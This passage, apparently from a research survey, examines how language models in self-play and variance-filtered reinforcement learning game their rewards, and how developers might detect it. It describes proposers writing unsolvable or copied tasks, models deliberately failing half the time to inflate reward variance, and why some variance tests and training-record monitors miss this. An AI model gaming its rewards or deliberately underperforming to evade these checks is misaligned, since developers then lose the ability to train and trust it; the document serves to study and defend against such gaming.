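where V is 1 for a valid task and 0 for an invalid one. An invalid task then earns nothing, however evenly the solver's results are divided.

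The proposer gets help from a library of "skills", each a set of instructions, examples and checks for one type of task. A task written with a skill is valid if it has the right format and passes both the skill's checks and a consistency test. In that test, the solver makes several attempts, and its most common answer must match the proposer's. Half of the training tasks come from a second stream that doesn't use skills or their checks.

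Huang and colleagues tested this on tool use, where a model must choose the right software function and fill in its inputs. After five iterations, self-play with skills raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 60.2 to 66.7. Self-play without skills raised it to 64.1. The solver's pass rate averaged about 0.57 on tasks written with skills and 0.70 on tasks written without them, so skills kept the tasks closer to the target of 0.5.

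The paper says that without the validity term, the difficulty reward often encourages reward hacking, because the proposer can write ill-posed or unsolvable tasks. None of the main experiments measures this. The version without skills still filters its tasks, so the comparison shows the benefit of the skill library, not of the filtering.

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) provides that evidence from a similar system, which trains models on open-ended tasks such as summaries and plans. The proposer writes a task based on a Wikipedia article, and the solver searches for information and writes an answer. A frozen copy of the starting model writes a list of criteria from the article and grades the answer by the share of criteria it meets. The proposer's reward peaks when the average grade is one half. It also depends on whether the task names its subject clearly and draws on the article.

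The team removed the quality checks in a test on an 8-billion-parameter model. The proposer drifted towards generic tasks that had little to do with the article but still led to middling grades. For the first two of three iterations, the solver scored about as well as one trained on checked tasks. In the third, its average score fell to 37.4, slightly below the 37.7 it had before training, while the solver trained on checked tasks reached 43.1. Each iteration had 20 training steps per role, so the drop appeared within 60 steps per role.

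This is the clearest case of a proposer gaming a reward designed to track variance, although the reward did not measure variance directly. With graded answers, the average can be one half while the variance is anywhere from zero to 0.25. If every answer to a generic task meets exactly half the criteria, the proposer gets the maximum reward, but the solver learns nothing because its grades have no variance.

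### Tasks that pass every check but repeat each other

Valid tasks of the right difficulty can still be poor training data if they are all alike. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) wanted to avoid running the solver on every task the proposer wrote. They trained a small network (a probe) to predict whether the solver would succeed in one to three of eight attempts, then rewarded the proposer according to the prediction.

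On programming puzzles for a 3-billion-parameter solver, the share of tasks that actually fell in this range rose from 10.1% to 20.0%, but the share on the most common topic, sorting, rose from 32% to about 74%. The proposer had met its target and the solver's results confirmed the predictions, so pass rates alone would not have revealed the concentration on one topic. When the team used two probes and rewarded the lower prediction, the most common topic still made up 69% of the tasks.

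### Rewarding the effect on the solver

The proposer rewards above are all based on difficulty. *CompassPlay* instead estimates whether learning a task would help the solver with something the developers care about. The developers choose a set of reference problems with trusted solutions. For each proposed task, the system calculates g, the gradient of the solver's error on a verified solution to that task, and g_ref, the gradient of its average error on the reference solutions. If the solver took a small training step of size η on the task, its error on the reference problems would fall by about

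η × (g · g_ref),

where the dot product is large when both gradients are long and point the same way. A proposer could raise this number just by writing tasks with long gradients, so the reward uses only the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Only tasks with mixed results are eligible.

The paper tested this in Absolute Zero's setting, with three runs of each method. The model had 7 billion parameters, and the reference set was 32 mathematics problems.

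| Proposer reward | Coding accuracy | Mathematics accuracy | Computing time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 55.0% | 48.0% | 70 GPU-hours |
| Absolute Zero's difficulty reward | 56.9% | 47.7% | 71 GPU-hours |
| Gradient alignment | 58.4% | 50.4% | 95 GPU-hours |

The coding gain is fairly reliable, because results varied by less than a point between runs. The mathematics gain of 2.7 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 2.9 among the new method's three runs. The new method also had mathematics problems to guide it, which Absolute Zero's reward lacked. After 69 GPU-hours each, the new method led by only 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

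A separate experiment used the same 3,323 Lean theorems as Bailey and colleagues. The proposer wrote a new theorem after reading one that the solver had already proved, and that proof also served as the reference. The proposer gamed the reward by copying the theorem it had read. A copy has nearly the same gradient as the original, so it earns a cosine close to 1. By round 75, 96% of the eligible theorems shared most of their wording with the theorem the proposer had just read. In an audit at round 39, 77.5% were identical to it except for the names of theorems and variables.

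The paper's remedy was to multiply the reward by 1 minus the overlap in wording. Copying then stayed below 0.5% from round 60 on. With this change, the solver proved as many theorems in 93 rounds as it did in 150 rounds with a difficulty reward, which saved 40% of the computing time. The final totals were nearly the same, 2,031 and 2,010, and each method was run only once. In the coding experiments, the proposer never saw the reference problems, so it could not copy them.

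### What each remedy could still let through

The table lists the different properties of a task that the remedies check, and what could get past each remedy. The last column is inferred from how the methods work, and the papers did not test most of it.

| Remedy | What it examines | What could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Quality judge (Self-Guided Self-Play) | Relevance, unnecessary assumptions and complexity | Faults that the scoring rules don't mention, and repeats of earlier tasks |
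| Two-run data gate | Whether a program runs and repeats its output | Trivial, repetitive or convoluted programs, and some random ones |
| Gated reward (Skill Self-Play) | Format, skill-specific checks and agreement with the solver's usual answer | Lucky guesses, and mistakes that proposer and solver share |
| Gradient alignment with a novelty factor | Similarity to the reference gradient and difference in wording | Reworded copies, and tasks that match the reference solutions only in style |

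The quality judge did well against a fault that the developers already knew about. Bailey and colleagues wrote its scoring rules after a long trial run in which they looked through the proposed theorems, noted flaws and added penalties for them. The rules mention "or" clauses explicitly. The proposer found no way round the penalties in 200 rounds, which is encouraging but does not show how the judge would handle a new kind of flaw. The team expects harder problems to need a Guide that learns during training.

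Running a program twice catches only some randomness. A program that prints one of two values with equal probability will give matching outputs half the time. One that prints an unusual value on 1% of runs will pass 98% of the time, although it would do little to raise reward variance. Extra runs would catch more programs of both kinds but require more computation.

The consistency test in Skill Self-Play has a similar weakness. Suppose a badly specified task has two equally plausible answers, and the solver picks one at random in each of ten attempts, the number used for tool-use tasks. The proposer's answer has a 38% chance of being the more common one. If it appears six times, the pass rate is 0.6 and the reward is 0.8, close to the maximum. The skill's own checks might reject such a task, but tasks from the stream without skills don't go through those checks. The test also rejects tasks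 that usually mislead the solver, even when the task is sound and the proposer's answer is correct.

Gradient alignment is the only one of the four rewards that doesn't favor tasks with pass rates near a particular value. Luck can make a task eligible by producing mixed results, but it doesn't by itself align the task's gradient with that of the reference set. The weakness of this reward is that a task would earn little for teaching something useful but unrelated to the 32 reference problems.

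## How can useful variance be told from manufactured variance?

Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times and succeeds four times. The reward variance is at its maximum, so a variance filter will keep the task. The mixed results could come from noise in the environment or the grader. They could come from switching, in which the model can already identify the better action but chooses at random between it and a worse one. They could also come from the model trying approaches that differ in quality when it can't yet identify the best one. The model has something new to learn only in the last case, but the eight rewards look the same in all three.

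### Splitting the variance

Let R be the reward and y a fixed response, or a fixed sequence of actions. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, holds that

Var(R) = E[Var(R|y)] + Var(E[R|y]).

The within-response variance, E[Var(R|y)], is how much the reward varies when the response stays the same. The between-response variance, Var(E[R|y]), is how much the average reward differs between responses. Only the between-response variance can contribute to the expected task gradient, as in the simpler formula from Wang and colleagues, where every response is equally noisy.

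Developers can measure the two parts by grading each response several times, or by replaying the same actions under new random seeds, the numbers that determine a simulator's chance events. Pu and colleagues' data gate, which runs each program twice, is a pass-or-fail version of this test.

For example, suppose a grader scores each of eight responses four times. An analysis of variance summarises the 32 scores in two numbers called mean squares. The within-response mean square is the variance among a response's four scores, averaged over the eight responses, here 0.50. The between-response mean square is four times the variance of the eight responses' average scores, here 0.90.

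The eight averages therefore have a variance of 0.90/4, or 0.225. Noise that remains after averaging four scores contributes 0.50/4, or 0.125, which leaves 0.10 for differences between responses. The total variance of a single score is 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60, so about one sixth of it could carry a signal, but a variance filter would measure only the total.

One task gives only a rough estimate. If the noise follows a bell curve, a 90% confidence interval for that one sixth runs from zero to 56%. Developers would need to combine many tasks of the same kind, such as all the tasks that use a particular tool.

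The estimate can also come out negative. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses the same formula to separate two causes of variation in its training results, and sets negative values to zero. Setting each task's negative estimate to zero before averaging would make pure noise look like a weak signal, because it removes errors in only one direction.

Developers could score each response twice and rank tasks by the covariance of the two scores across responses, instead of by the variance. If the two scores are independent given the response, their covariance equals Var(E[R|y]), the variance in expected reward between responses, so scoring noise would add nothing to it on average.

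### How noisy are real graders?

A language model acting as a judge often gives different verdicts on the same answer, unlike a program that compares the answer with a key. *ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) measured this on 1,000 varied prompts. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a larger model scored every response 16 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

They compared the 16 resulting rankings of each set of responses using Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The median was 0.614, which implies an average correlation of about 0.59 between two rankings of the same eight responses. For some responses, the standard deviation of the scores reached about 4.5. That is close to the maximum for this scale, which requires about half the scores to be 1 and half to be 10. Patel and colleagues conjecture that stable training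 needs a W of at least 0.9.

Repeated grading also improved training slightly. With one score per response, the trained model won 53.2% of comparisons with its starting version. Using the most common of 16 scores raised this to 54.6%, and using 32 scores did no better. With a single score per response, changing the advantage calculation so that one extreme score has less influence raised the win rate to 57.2%.

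Pass-or-fail graders can be noisy too. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in automatic grading. If a grader passes a wrong answer with probability a and fails a right one with probability b, whatever the response, the measured pass rate is

a + Jp, where J = 1 − a − b

and p is the true pass rate. It follows that the between-response variance is J²p(1−p). The table applies this to the error rates that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) added to an accurate grader as a test, 10% for wrong answers and 20% for right ones.

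| True pass rate | True variance | Measured variance | Between responses | Share that could carry signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.160 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.197 | 0.044 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.248 | 0.123 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.141 | 0.044 | 31% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0% |

If a model has completely mastered a task but deliberately fails it one time in five, a variance filter would rank that task above one the model solves one time in ten. DAPO's dynamic sampling, which discards only groups whose rollouts all succeed or all fail, would keep the mastered task about 97% of the time with 16 rollouts per group.

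Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Plesner and colleagues in which reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation result within two points of a clean run. Reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that a group whose rewards are all equal stays that way when all of them are reversed, so it still has no effect on the update. Reversing only one of those rewards gives the group variance it should not have.

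### Errors that repeat

Repeated grading can't detect an error that the grader makes every time. If the answer key has 1/2 and the grader compares text, it will always reject 0.5. Responses that differ only in notation then get different rewards, and repeated grading makes the difference look like signal. Such errors are common. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and they had most often been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

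Developers can look for these errors by changing the presentation while keeping the meaning the same. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) estimates a language-model judge's error this way, from the spread of its scores across equivalent versions. It finds that GRPO performs worse when this error is large compared with the true differences in quality within a group. Adding more judges may help less than expected, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review found that nine leading models provided only about two independent votes.

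A wrong answer key is harder to detect. A variance filter drops the task if the model always answers correctly, because every reward is zero, but keeps it if the model sometimes makes the same mistake as the key, because the rewards then vary. The filter therefore tends to keep the mislabelled tasks that can do harm, since training on them rewards the mistake.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested this kind of error by using a model's own wrong answers as the answer key. Dynamic sampling did no better than plain GRPO on this data. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Rechecking the keys was the only remedy that worked.

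### Why deliberate switching passes the test

Suppose the model knows how to solve a task but deliberately gives a wrong answer half the time. An accurate grader will pass each right answer and fail each wrong one every time it grades them, so the within-response variance is zero and all the variance is between responses. Deliberate switching therefore does better on this test than most honest work graded by a noisy judge.

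As the formula implies, the test measures whether the reward depends on the response, and here it does. It can't show why the model wrote a particular response.

Replaying the same actions under new seeds would still expose a model that inflated its variance by choosing actions with random outcomes, because the rewards would change. This form of inflation is also more likely to last.

### Testing whether the model learns

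To detect switching, developers can train on the task and check whether its pass rate rises as much as it did on comparable tasks with the same starting pass rate. They need this comparison because the task's variance gives only an upper limit on the rise.

The table shows what should happen in each case, assuming the training itself works.

| Source of variance | Share between responses | Pass rate during training |
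|---|---|---|
| Noise in environment or grader | Near zero | Stays flat |
| Switching that training corrects | Near 100% | Rises quickly, then variance disappears |
| Switching that persists | Near 100% | Stays flat |
| Differences the model can learn from | High | Rises |
| Wrong key or exploitable grader | High | Rises, but true accuracy doesn't |

The suspicious combination is high between-response variance with a flat pass rate. A practical version of the test has three steps:

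1. Measure the pass rates of the suspect tasks again with fresh rollouts. Some will have looked half-solved only by chance and will move back towards their true pass rates without any training.
2. Train one copy of the model on the suspect tasks and another on comparison tasks with the same starting pass rates, using the same number of updates.
3. Measure both sets again, preferably against answers that the developers have checked independently.

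Independent answers matter because a model can learn to satisfy a faulty grader. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a grader for arithmetic tasks wrongly rewarded responses that used the word "python". True accuracy was 0.6% after training with this grader, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate one. Those tasks would have easily passed the learning test if it had relied on the faulty grader's rewards.

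The test also needs many rollouts. On a single task, a rise from 50% to 60% equals two standard errors only with about 200 rollouts before training and 200 after. Averaging over many tasks reduces the number needed per task. With 50 tasks and 16 rollouts per task both before and after training, the standard error of the average change is about 2.5 percentage points.

### Flat tasks in an ordinary run

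*Beyond Solvability* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of how often honest tasks would fail this test. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 2,048 mathematics problems for 20 complete passes through the data (epochs). The model attempted each problem 16 times per epoch. Tasks with similar starting pass rates often developed very differently, and the team sorted the tasks into six profiles.

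| Profile | Tasks | Typical course |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 200 | Steady rise of more than 40 points |
| Sluggish | 394 | Gradual or uneven rise, usually 15 to 40 points |
| Ineffective | 253 | Change of between −5 and +15 points |
| Mastered | 659 | Above 90% from the start |
| Unlearned | 527 | Still below 10% at the end |
| Forgetting | 15 | Fall of more than 5 points |

The 253 "ineffective" tasks are the most likely to raise a false alarm. Most had intermediate pass rates, so their rewards kept varying, but 20 epochs of training barely improved those rates. They made up 12% of all tasks and 29% of those that were neither mastered nor unlearned. The run chose tasks uniformly at random, so the model could not have affected its training data by inflating its variance. Persistent variance is therefore common even without gaming.

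If a model gamed ten tasks in a pool like this one and the test flagged all ten, the test would also flag about 253 tasks the model had not gamed, so fewer than 4% of the flags would be correct.

Developers could reduce false alarms by comparing a run's results with those of another run. Zhou and colleagues trained on two sets of 512 tasks each, with 256 tasks in common, and the shared tasks mostly got the same profile in both runs. Agreement was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A task that stays flat in both runs is probably hard to learn from. A model that stopped improving on tasks a similar model had learned steadily would be more suspicious.

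Even if an alarm about gaming is false, it may be a good reason to drop the task. Zhou and colleagues divided tasks into three groups by starting pass rate, then split each group into a half that improved more and a half that improved less, with the same average starting pass rate in both. They trained a separate model on each half and tested each model on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Average starting pass rate | Best accuracy, less improved half | Best accuracy, more improved half |
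|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 33.8% | 43.4% |
| 17% | 36.1% | 39.1% |
| 68% | 38.7% | 39.8% |

The more improved half gave better results in every group, and on logic puzzles too. The 9.6-point gap in the first row probably overstates the benefit, since accuracy averaged over the whole run differed by less than two points. The halves were matched only on average pass rate, so their average reward variances may have differed. A set of tasks that are each solved half the time has the same average pass rate as a set in which half the tasks are always solved and half never are, but its average reward variance is much higher.

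All these tasks had rewards of 0 or 1. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for graded rewards, where a model gives up the least by inflating variance.

### What the tests cost

Scoring each response four times needs no new responses from the model, but it takes four times as many calls to the grader. Patel and colleagues note that a judge's score often costs more than the response. Developers could check only a sample. With 128 rollouts per step, as in RAGEN-2, scoring the 16 rollouts of one prompt three more times every ten steps would increase the number of scores by less than 4%.

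The learning test takes much more compute. With 50 suspect tasks and 50 comparison tasks, measuring pass rates before and after takes 3,200 rollouts, the equivalent of 25 training steps of that size. Training on each task 20 times, with 16 rollouts each time, takes another 32,000 rollouts, or 250 steps. RAGEN-2's training runs lasted at most 400 steps.

TrajVal, a method from Zhou and colleagues that uses less compute, trains on a random sample of 512 tasks and then measures the improvement on the whole pool. Its estimates of the final pass rates had a rank correlation of 0.88 with those from the 20-epoch run. Zhou and colleagues describe the added compute as small because the sample is only about 3% of the 17,398-task pool. But TrajVal goes through the sample 20 times, for a total of 10,240 task visits, compared with 17,398 in the main mathematics run. The added compute is easier to justify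 if several models share the results, and estimates from one model did help train larger ones.

Developers can also run a rough version of the learning test without extra measurements. The filter already measures a pass rate each time it checks a task, so they can record these rates and look for tasks that have been kept many times but whose pass rates haven't improved. This can't separate the effect of training on the task from the effect of training on everything else, but it can identify candidates for the full test.

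### When the environment can't be reset

To use replay, developers must be able to reset the environment to its starting state. This is easy in a simulator such as FrozenLake, where slips come from a random-number generator, but often impossible on a live website. Even in a simulator, replay can mislead if the agent reacts to random events. An agent would normally change its plan after a slip, but a replay repeats the original moves and may fail where the agent would have recovered. Replay therefore works best when y is complete before any random event occurs, as with a finished program.

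The formula suggests some substitutes, though they would need testing. Developers can save each rollout and grade it again, which measures noise in the grader but not in the environment. They can also compare rollouts in which the agent happened to take the same actions, since any difference in reward must come from chance. This comparison works only if the agent has few enough options for exact repeats to occur.

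Another option for pass-or-fail rewards is to measure the grader's error rates on examples with known answers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates one pair of error rates from a small set of such examples and uses them to correct the updates. The same rates could correct a variance filter. Rearranging the earlier formula gives a true pass rate of (measured pass rate − a)/J. With the error rates in the table, a measured pass rate of 0.8 corresponds to a true pass rate of 1, so the corrected variance is zero and the filter would drop the task.

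However, a single pair of rates can be badly wrong for particular tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without an answer key that rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The share of wrong answers it caught also fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them became stronger. Developers would therefore have to measure the rates separately for different kinds of task and remeasure them as training continues.

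If none of these methods is possible, developers can leave such tasks out of the variance ranking and give them, as a group, a fixed share of each batch. The model could still produce variance on these tasks, but that variance would not affect how often they appear in training.

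## Which measurements reveal gaming over a long run?

Regrading responses and training test copies of a model take too much work to do at every step. Over thousands of steps, developers need measurements that take less work, which they can track continuously and use to decide when to run the full tests. The most direct is the gap between the training score and a reference score, a measure of real performance that isn't used in training.

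The training score alone can fail to distinguish success from an exploit. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, describes a simulated robot that cleans a grid of 25 cells. A sensor awards points for cells that don't look dirty, so the robot can earn them by carrying dirt to a bin or by covering it with a rug. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written program that only covered dirt averaged 24.0 points and delivered none of the four pieces to the bin. Another that carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 points and delivered an average of 3.6 pieces. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch the proxy gap.

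### How the gap grows during training

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured the gap between proxy and intended rewards for language models. Because human judgements are expensive, the team used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then trained a language model to get high scores from a proxy and graded its responses with both the proxy and the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

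The team plotted these scores against the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

gold score = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants that the team fitted for each proxy. The score peaks when d = e^(α/β − 1). The team couldn't find a formula that fitted the proxy's own score well, but at high divergence that score seemed to keep growing roughly in proportion to d, so it would not have warned developers of the peak. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap was about the same size.

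Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how the safe distance depends on the proxy's training data. In their theory, the best possible gain in the gold score is roughly proportional to

√min(K, log M),

where K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Once K passes about log M, moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit, and the model risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Data helps only slowly. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6, and its square root by about 25%. The formula fitted their experiments well, with R² between 97% and 99%.

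Developers could therefore use the KL divergence to decide when to check the reference score more often. The divergence can't replace that score, because a model's outputs can change a lot in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold score.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the gap between training reward and response quality step by step. One language-model judge graded the quality of each response, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a planted feature, such as praise for itself. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the total and could see at any time how much of it came from the bonus. They tested four features on two sets of tasks, and in six of the eight combinations the model learned to exploit the bonus while the quality score levelled off or fell.

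### A gap that doesn't grow

A gap can also be present from the start and do little harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming tasks with about three tests each, and another on the same tasks with about a hundred. The weaker tests accepted many wrong programs, which inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. After 400 steps, the copy trained on the weaker tests was 0.20 points behind on tasks that neither had trained on, with an upper bound of 0.75 points. The share of wrong programs that passed reached its long-run level within the first few steps and didn't grow, even when Zhang doubled the length of the run.

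Growth in the gap is therefore a better sign of gaming than its size. Developers can measure the starting gap with little compute. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each task from the model and counted those that passed the weaker tests but failed the stronger ones. Across tasks, this count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the number of false passes during training.

### Why the training record isn't enough

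Reference scores cost money, but developers can't detect every kind of gaming from the data that training already produces. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic grader checks each response. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that developers can't use the data from training to detect gaming in which the grader accepts wrong responses.

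Suppose the grader passes 60% of responses and 10% of those are wrong. Later it passes 70%, and 30% of those are wrong. The reward has risen by ten points, but the share of responses that are correct has fallen from 54% to 49%.

Two training runs could have the same tasks, grader and starting model, but in one every response that passes is correct, while in the other some are wrong. Correctness affects training only through the grader, so the rewards, gradients and probabilities would differ only by random variation that is equally likely in either run. A monitor that uses only these measurements would raise an alarm equally often in both, so if it catches 90% of the runs with gaming, it also raises a false alarm in 90% of the runs without it.

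Moya and colleagues conclude that developers need outside information about correctness, such as an audit of a sample of accepted responses. However, their result doesn't cover every way to inflate reward variance. A model can also inflate it by deliberately failing half the time, even if the grader makes no mistakes. The training record could contain evidence of this, such as pass rates that never improve.

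### Keeping the reference score independent

If developers train on the reference tasks, the model can learn the answers or the grader's mistakes, and the reference score will rise along with the training score. Repeatedly choosing models by their reference score also inflates the score, though to a lesser degree. A test of 500 tasks with a pass rate of 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If a team tested 100 equally good checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and the errors were independent, the highest score would overstate that checkpoint's ability by 5.6 points on average. The real figure would be smaller because tests on the same tasks share some of their error. A team can avoid the problem by using one set of tasks for decisions and another for monitoring.

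Reference tasks also need replacing over time, because some may end up in later training data and scores can't rise once the model has mastered the whole set. But new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones, which would look like a change in the model. To correct for this, developers can replace part of the set at a time and run a saved early checkpoint on both the old tasks and their replacements. If the checkpoint scores 40% on the old tasks and 35% on the new ones, about five points of any drop in the current model's score on that part of the set probably come from the change in tasks.

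The reference grader shouldn't share the training grader's weaknesses. In the experiment by Wang, Hao and colleagues, the model rewarded for praising itself on instruction-following tasks scored 23.7 on IFBench, an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without a bonus. On Arena-Hard, where a language model chooses between two answers, the self-praising model scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the other. The team suspects that the habits the model learned in training also raised its Arena-Hard score. A developer who used only Arena-Hard as a reference would have seen an improvement.

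### What variance inflation would do to the gap

Ordinary reward hacking raises the training score above the reference score, but variance inflation could have the opposite effect. Suppose a model starts to fail half the time on 5% of its training tasks, all of which it could otherwise solve every time. Its average training score falls by 2.5 points. If it behaves normally on the reference tasks, its training score drops relative to its reference score, so a monitor that flags only training scores that are too high would miss it. If the model also fails on similar reference tasks, both scores fall and the gap may not change.

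Inflation through luck would be even harder to detect, because a gamble with the same average reward as a safe choice leaves the training score unchanged. But the noisy tasks take up room in each batch, so the reference score rises more slowly than it should. To notice the slowdown, developers need a comparison, such as a shorter run on the same tasks without the filter.

The filter can also distort the gap. It drops tasks once the model has mastered them, so the pass rate on the remaining tasks can stay near one half even as the model improves. Developers should calculate the training score from all rollouts, including those the filter removes.

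### Testing whether reasoning depends on the prompt

RAGEN-2 includes another measurement for long runs, which its team built to detect template collapse, where the reasoning stays fluent but would fit any prompt. It estimates mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, here how much the reasoning reveals about the prompt. The simplest version works like this for a batch of 64 prompts:

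1. The model writes several reasoning traces for each prompt.
2. For every trace, the system calculates how likely the model would have been to write that exact text in response to each of the 64 prompts.
3. A trace counts as a match if the prompt that really produced it gives the highest likelihood.
4. The score is the share of traces that match.

If the reasoning ignores the prompt, the score will be around chance, which is 1/64 (1.6%) in a batch of 64 prompts and 1/8 (12.5%) in a batch of eight, so scores from batches of different sizes aren't comparable.

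A second version measures how much better a reasoning trace fits its true prompt than it fits the prompts on average. It takes the logarithm of the trace's likelihood under the true prompt, subtracts the logarithm of its average likelihood over all the prompts, and divides by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the trace. The result is close to zero when the reasoning fits every prompt equally well. It can't exceed log 64 divided by the length of the trace, which is 0.042 for 100 tokens and 0.083 for 50. Shorter reasoning could therefore raise this raw measure even if the link to the prompt were no stronger. Wang and colleagues report that reasoning became shorter during training in all eight environments where they measured it. For monitoring, they also divide the measure by a running estimate of its spread.

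In training without a filter, the matching score fell well before task performance did, while entropy stayed high. When the team compared runs with different filter and regularisation settings, the best version of the measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. A correlation of 0.39 is modest, and in the team's experiment with trajectory-level filtering, success rose even though the measure fell sharply.

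Nobody has tested the measure on variance inflation. It might detect a model that applies the same gamble to every prompt, because the model would have little reason to refer to each prompt's details. It would probably miss a model that reasons carefully about each problem and then gives a wrong answer on purpose. A model that begins every trace by copying out the prompt would also get a high matching score, even if the rest of its reasoning was formulaic.

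### Three proposed signals for variance inflation

No experiment has yet shown that the following proposed signals can detect variance inflation. They all use data that a variance filter or self-play system already produces.

One signal is how few prompts hold most of the variance. If the variances in a batch are V₁ to V₈, the effective number of prompts is

(V₁ + … + V₈)² / (V₁² + … + V₈²).

The effective number is 8 when all the variances are equal and 1 when a single prompt has all the variance. In the earlier example of crowding, where one prompt's variance rose from 2 to 20 and then to 60, the effective number falls from 5.8 to 1.7 and then to 1.2. With rewards of 0 or 1, no prompt can dominate a batch so completely, so developers would need to add up each prompt's variance over several hundred steps. They could also group prompts by type to see, for example, whether tasks that use one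 tool account for a growing share of the total variance.

Healthy runs also concentrate variance in fewer prompts as more prompts reach zero variance. A low effective number is therefore suspicious only if it is much lower than in a clean run at the same stage.

A second signal is how long a prompt stays in training without its pass rate improving. For each prompt, the system could count how many times the filter has selected it since its pass rate last rose by, say, ten points. A pass rate from 16 rollouts has a standard error of 12.5 points when the true rate is 50%, so the system should average over about ten groups, which reduces the error to four points. The average must include groups that the filter dropped, because the filter keeps only groups with mixed results, and those alone would make an improving prompt look stuck. Many prompts also fail to improve without any gaming, so a sudden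 rise in the number of stuck prompts would be more informative than the number itself.

The third signal, for models that write their own tasks, is a change in the form of those tasks. Developers could record the length, topic and structure of a sample of early tasks and compare later samples with it. A simple measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each category, which is 0 if the shares are unchanged and 1 if the two samples have no category in common. In the puzzle experiment by Wolf and colleagues, where sorting tasks grew from 32% to about 74%, this measure would have been at least 0.42. It would also have detected the spread of "or" conclusions in Lean self-play if the developers had counted them.

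Each signal can only pick out tasks that deserve a closer look. Regrading or replaying them can then separate noise from differences between responses.

### When does gaming begin?

Developers can't assume that a run is safe for a fixed number of steps. In the six runs that Wang, Hao and colleagues studied, exploitation began at steps ranging from 68 to 478. The team defined the start as the step by which the gap and the share of high-scoring responses with the planted feature had both passed a threshold. For one run, different thresholds put the start anywhere from step 301 to step 443. The model tended to find a feature sooner if it already appeared more often in good responses than in bad ones. Once exploitation had begun, it usually spread quickly. In five of the six runs, the feature became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps.

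*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks with exploitable loopholes. It defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts used a loophole. Onset varied widely between training settings, and a model that cheated more often before training sometimes took longer to reach it. Even runs with identical settings differed. Using the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five others gave an average error of 23.5%.

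Their simulator did better, with an error of 11.3%. For every task, it tracks the probabilities of a correct response, a hack or anything else, and it learns how each batch changes them from ten runs of a smaller model. In both the simulations and later training runs, hacking began earlier with more rollouts per prompt. This matters for variance filters, which need several rollouts per prompt to estimate the variance. Developers could use such predictions to decide when to check most often, but the simulator can only predict kinds of hacking that they already know how to detect.

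### False alarms over thousands of checks

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 will raise an average of ten false alarms over 10,000 checks, and twenty such monitors will raise an average of 200. Developers who have to investigate that many may start to ignore alarms.

A common rule is to raise an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations above its normal level. If readings follow a bell curve, this happens by chance about once in 740 checks. The rule works well for large jumps but poorly for small, lasting changes, because it uses only one reading at a time. If the average rises by half a standard deviation and stays there, the alarm takes about 160 checks to go off.

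A cumulative-sum rule adds up the evidence instead. Let z be the latest reading, in standard deviations above its normal level. After each check, the system updates a running total C:

new C = max(0, old C + z − k).

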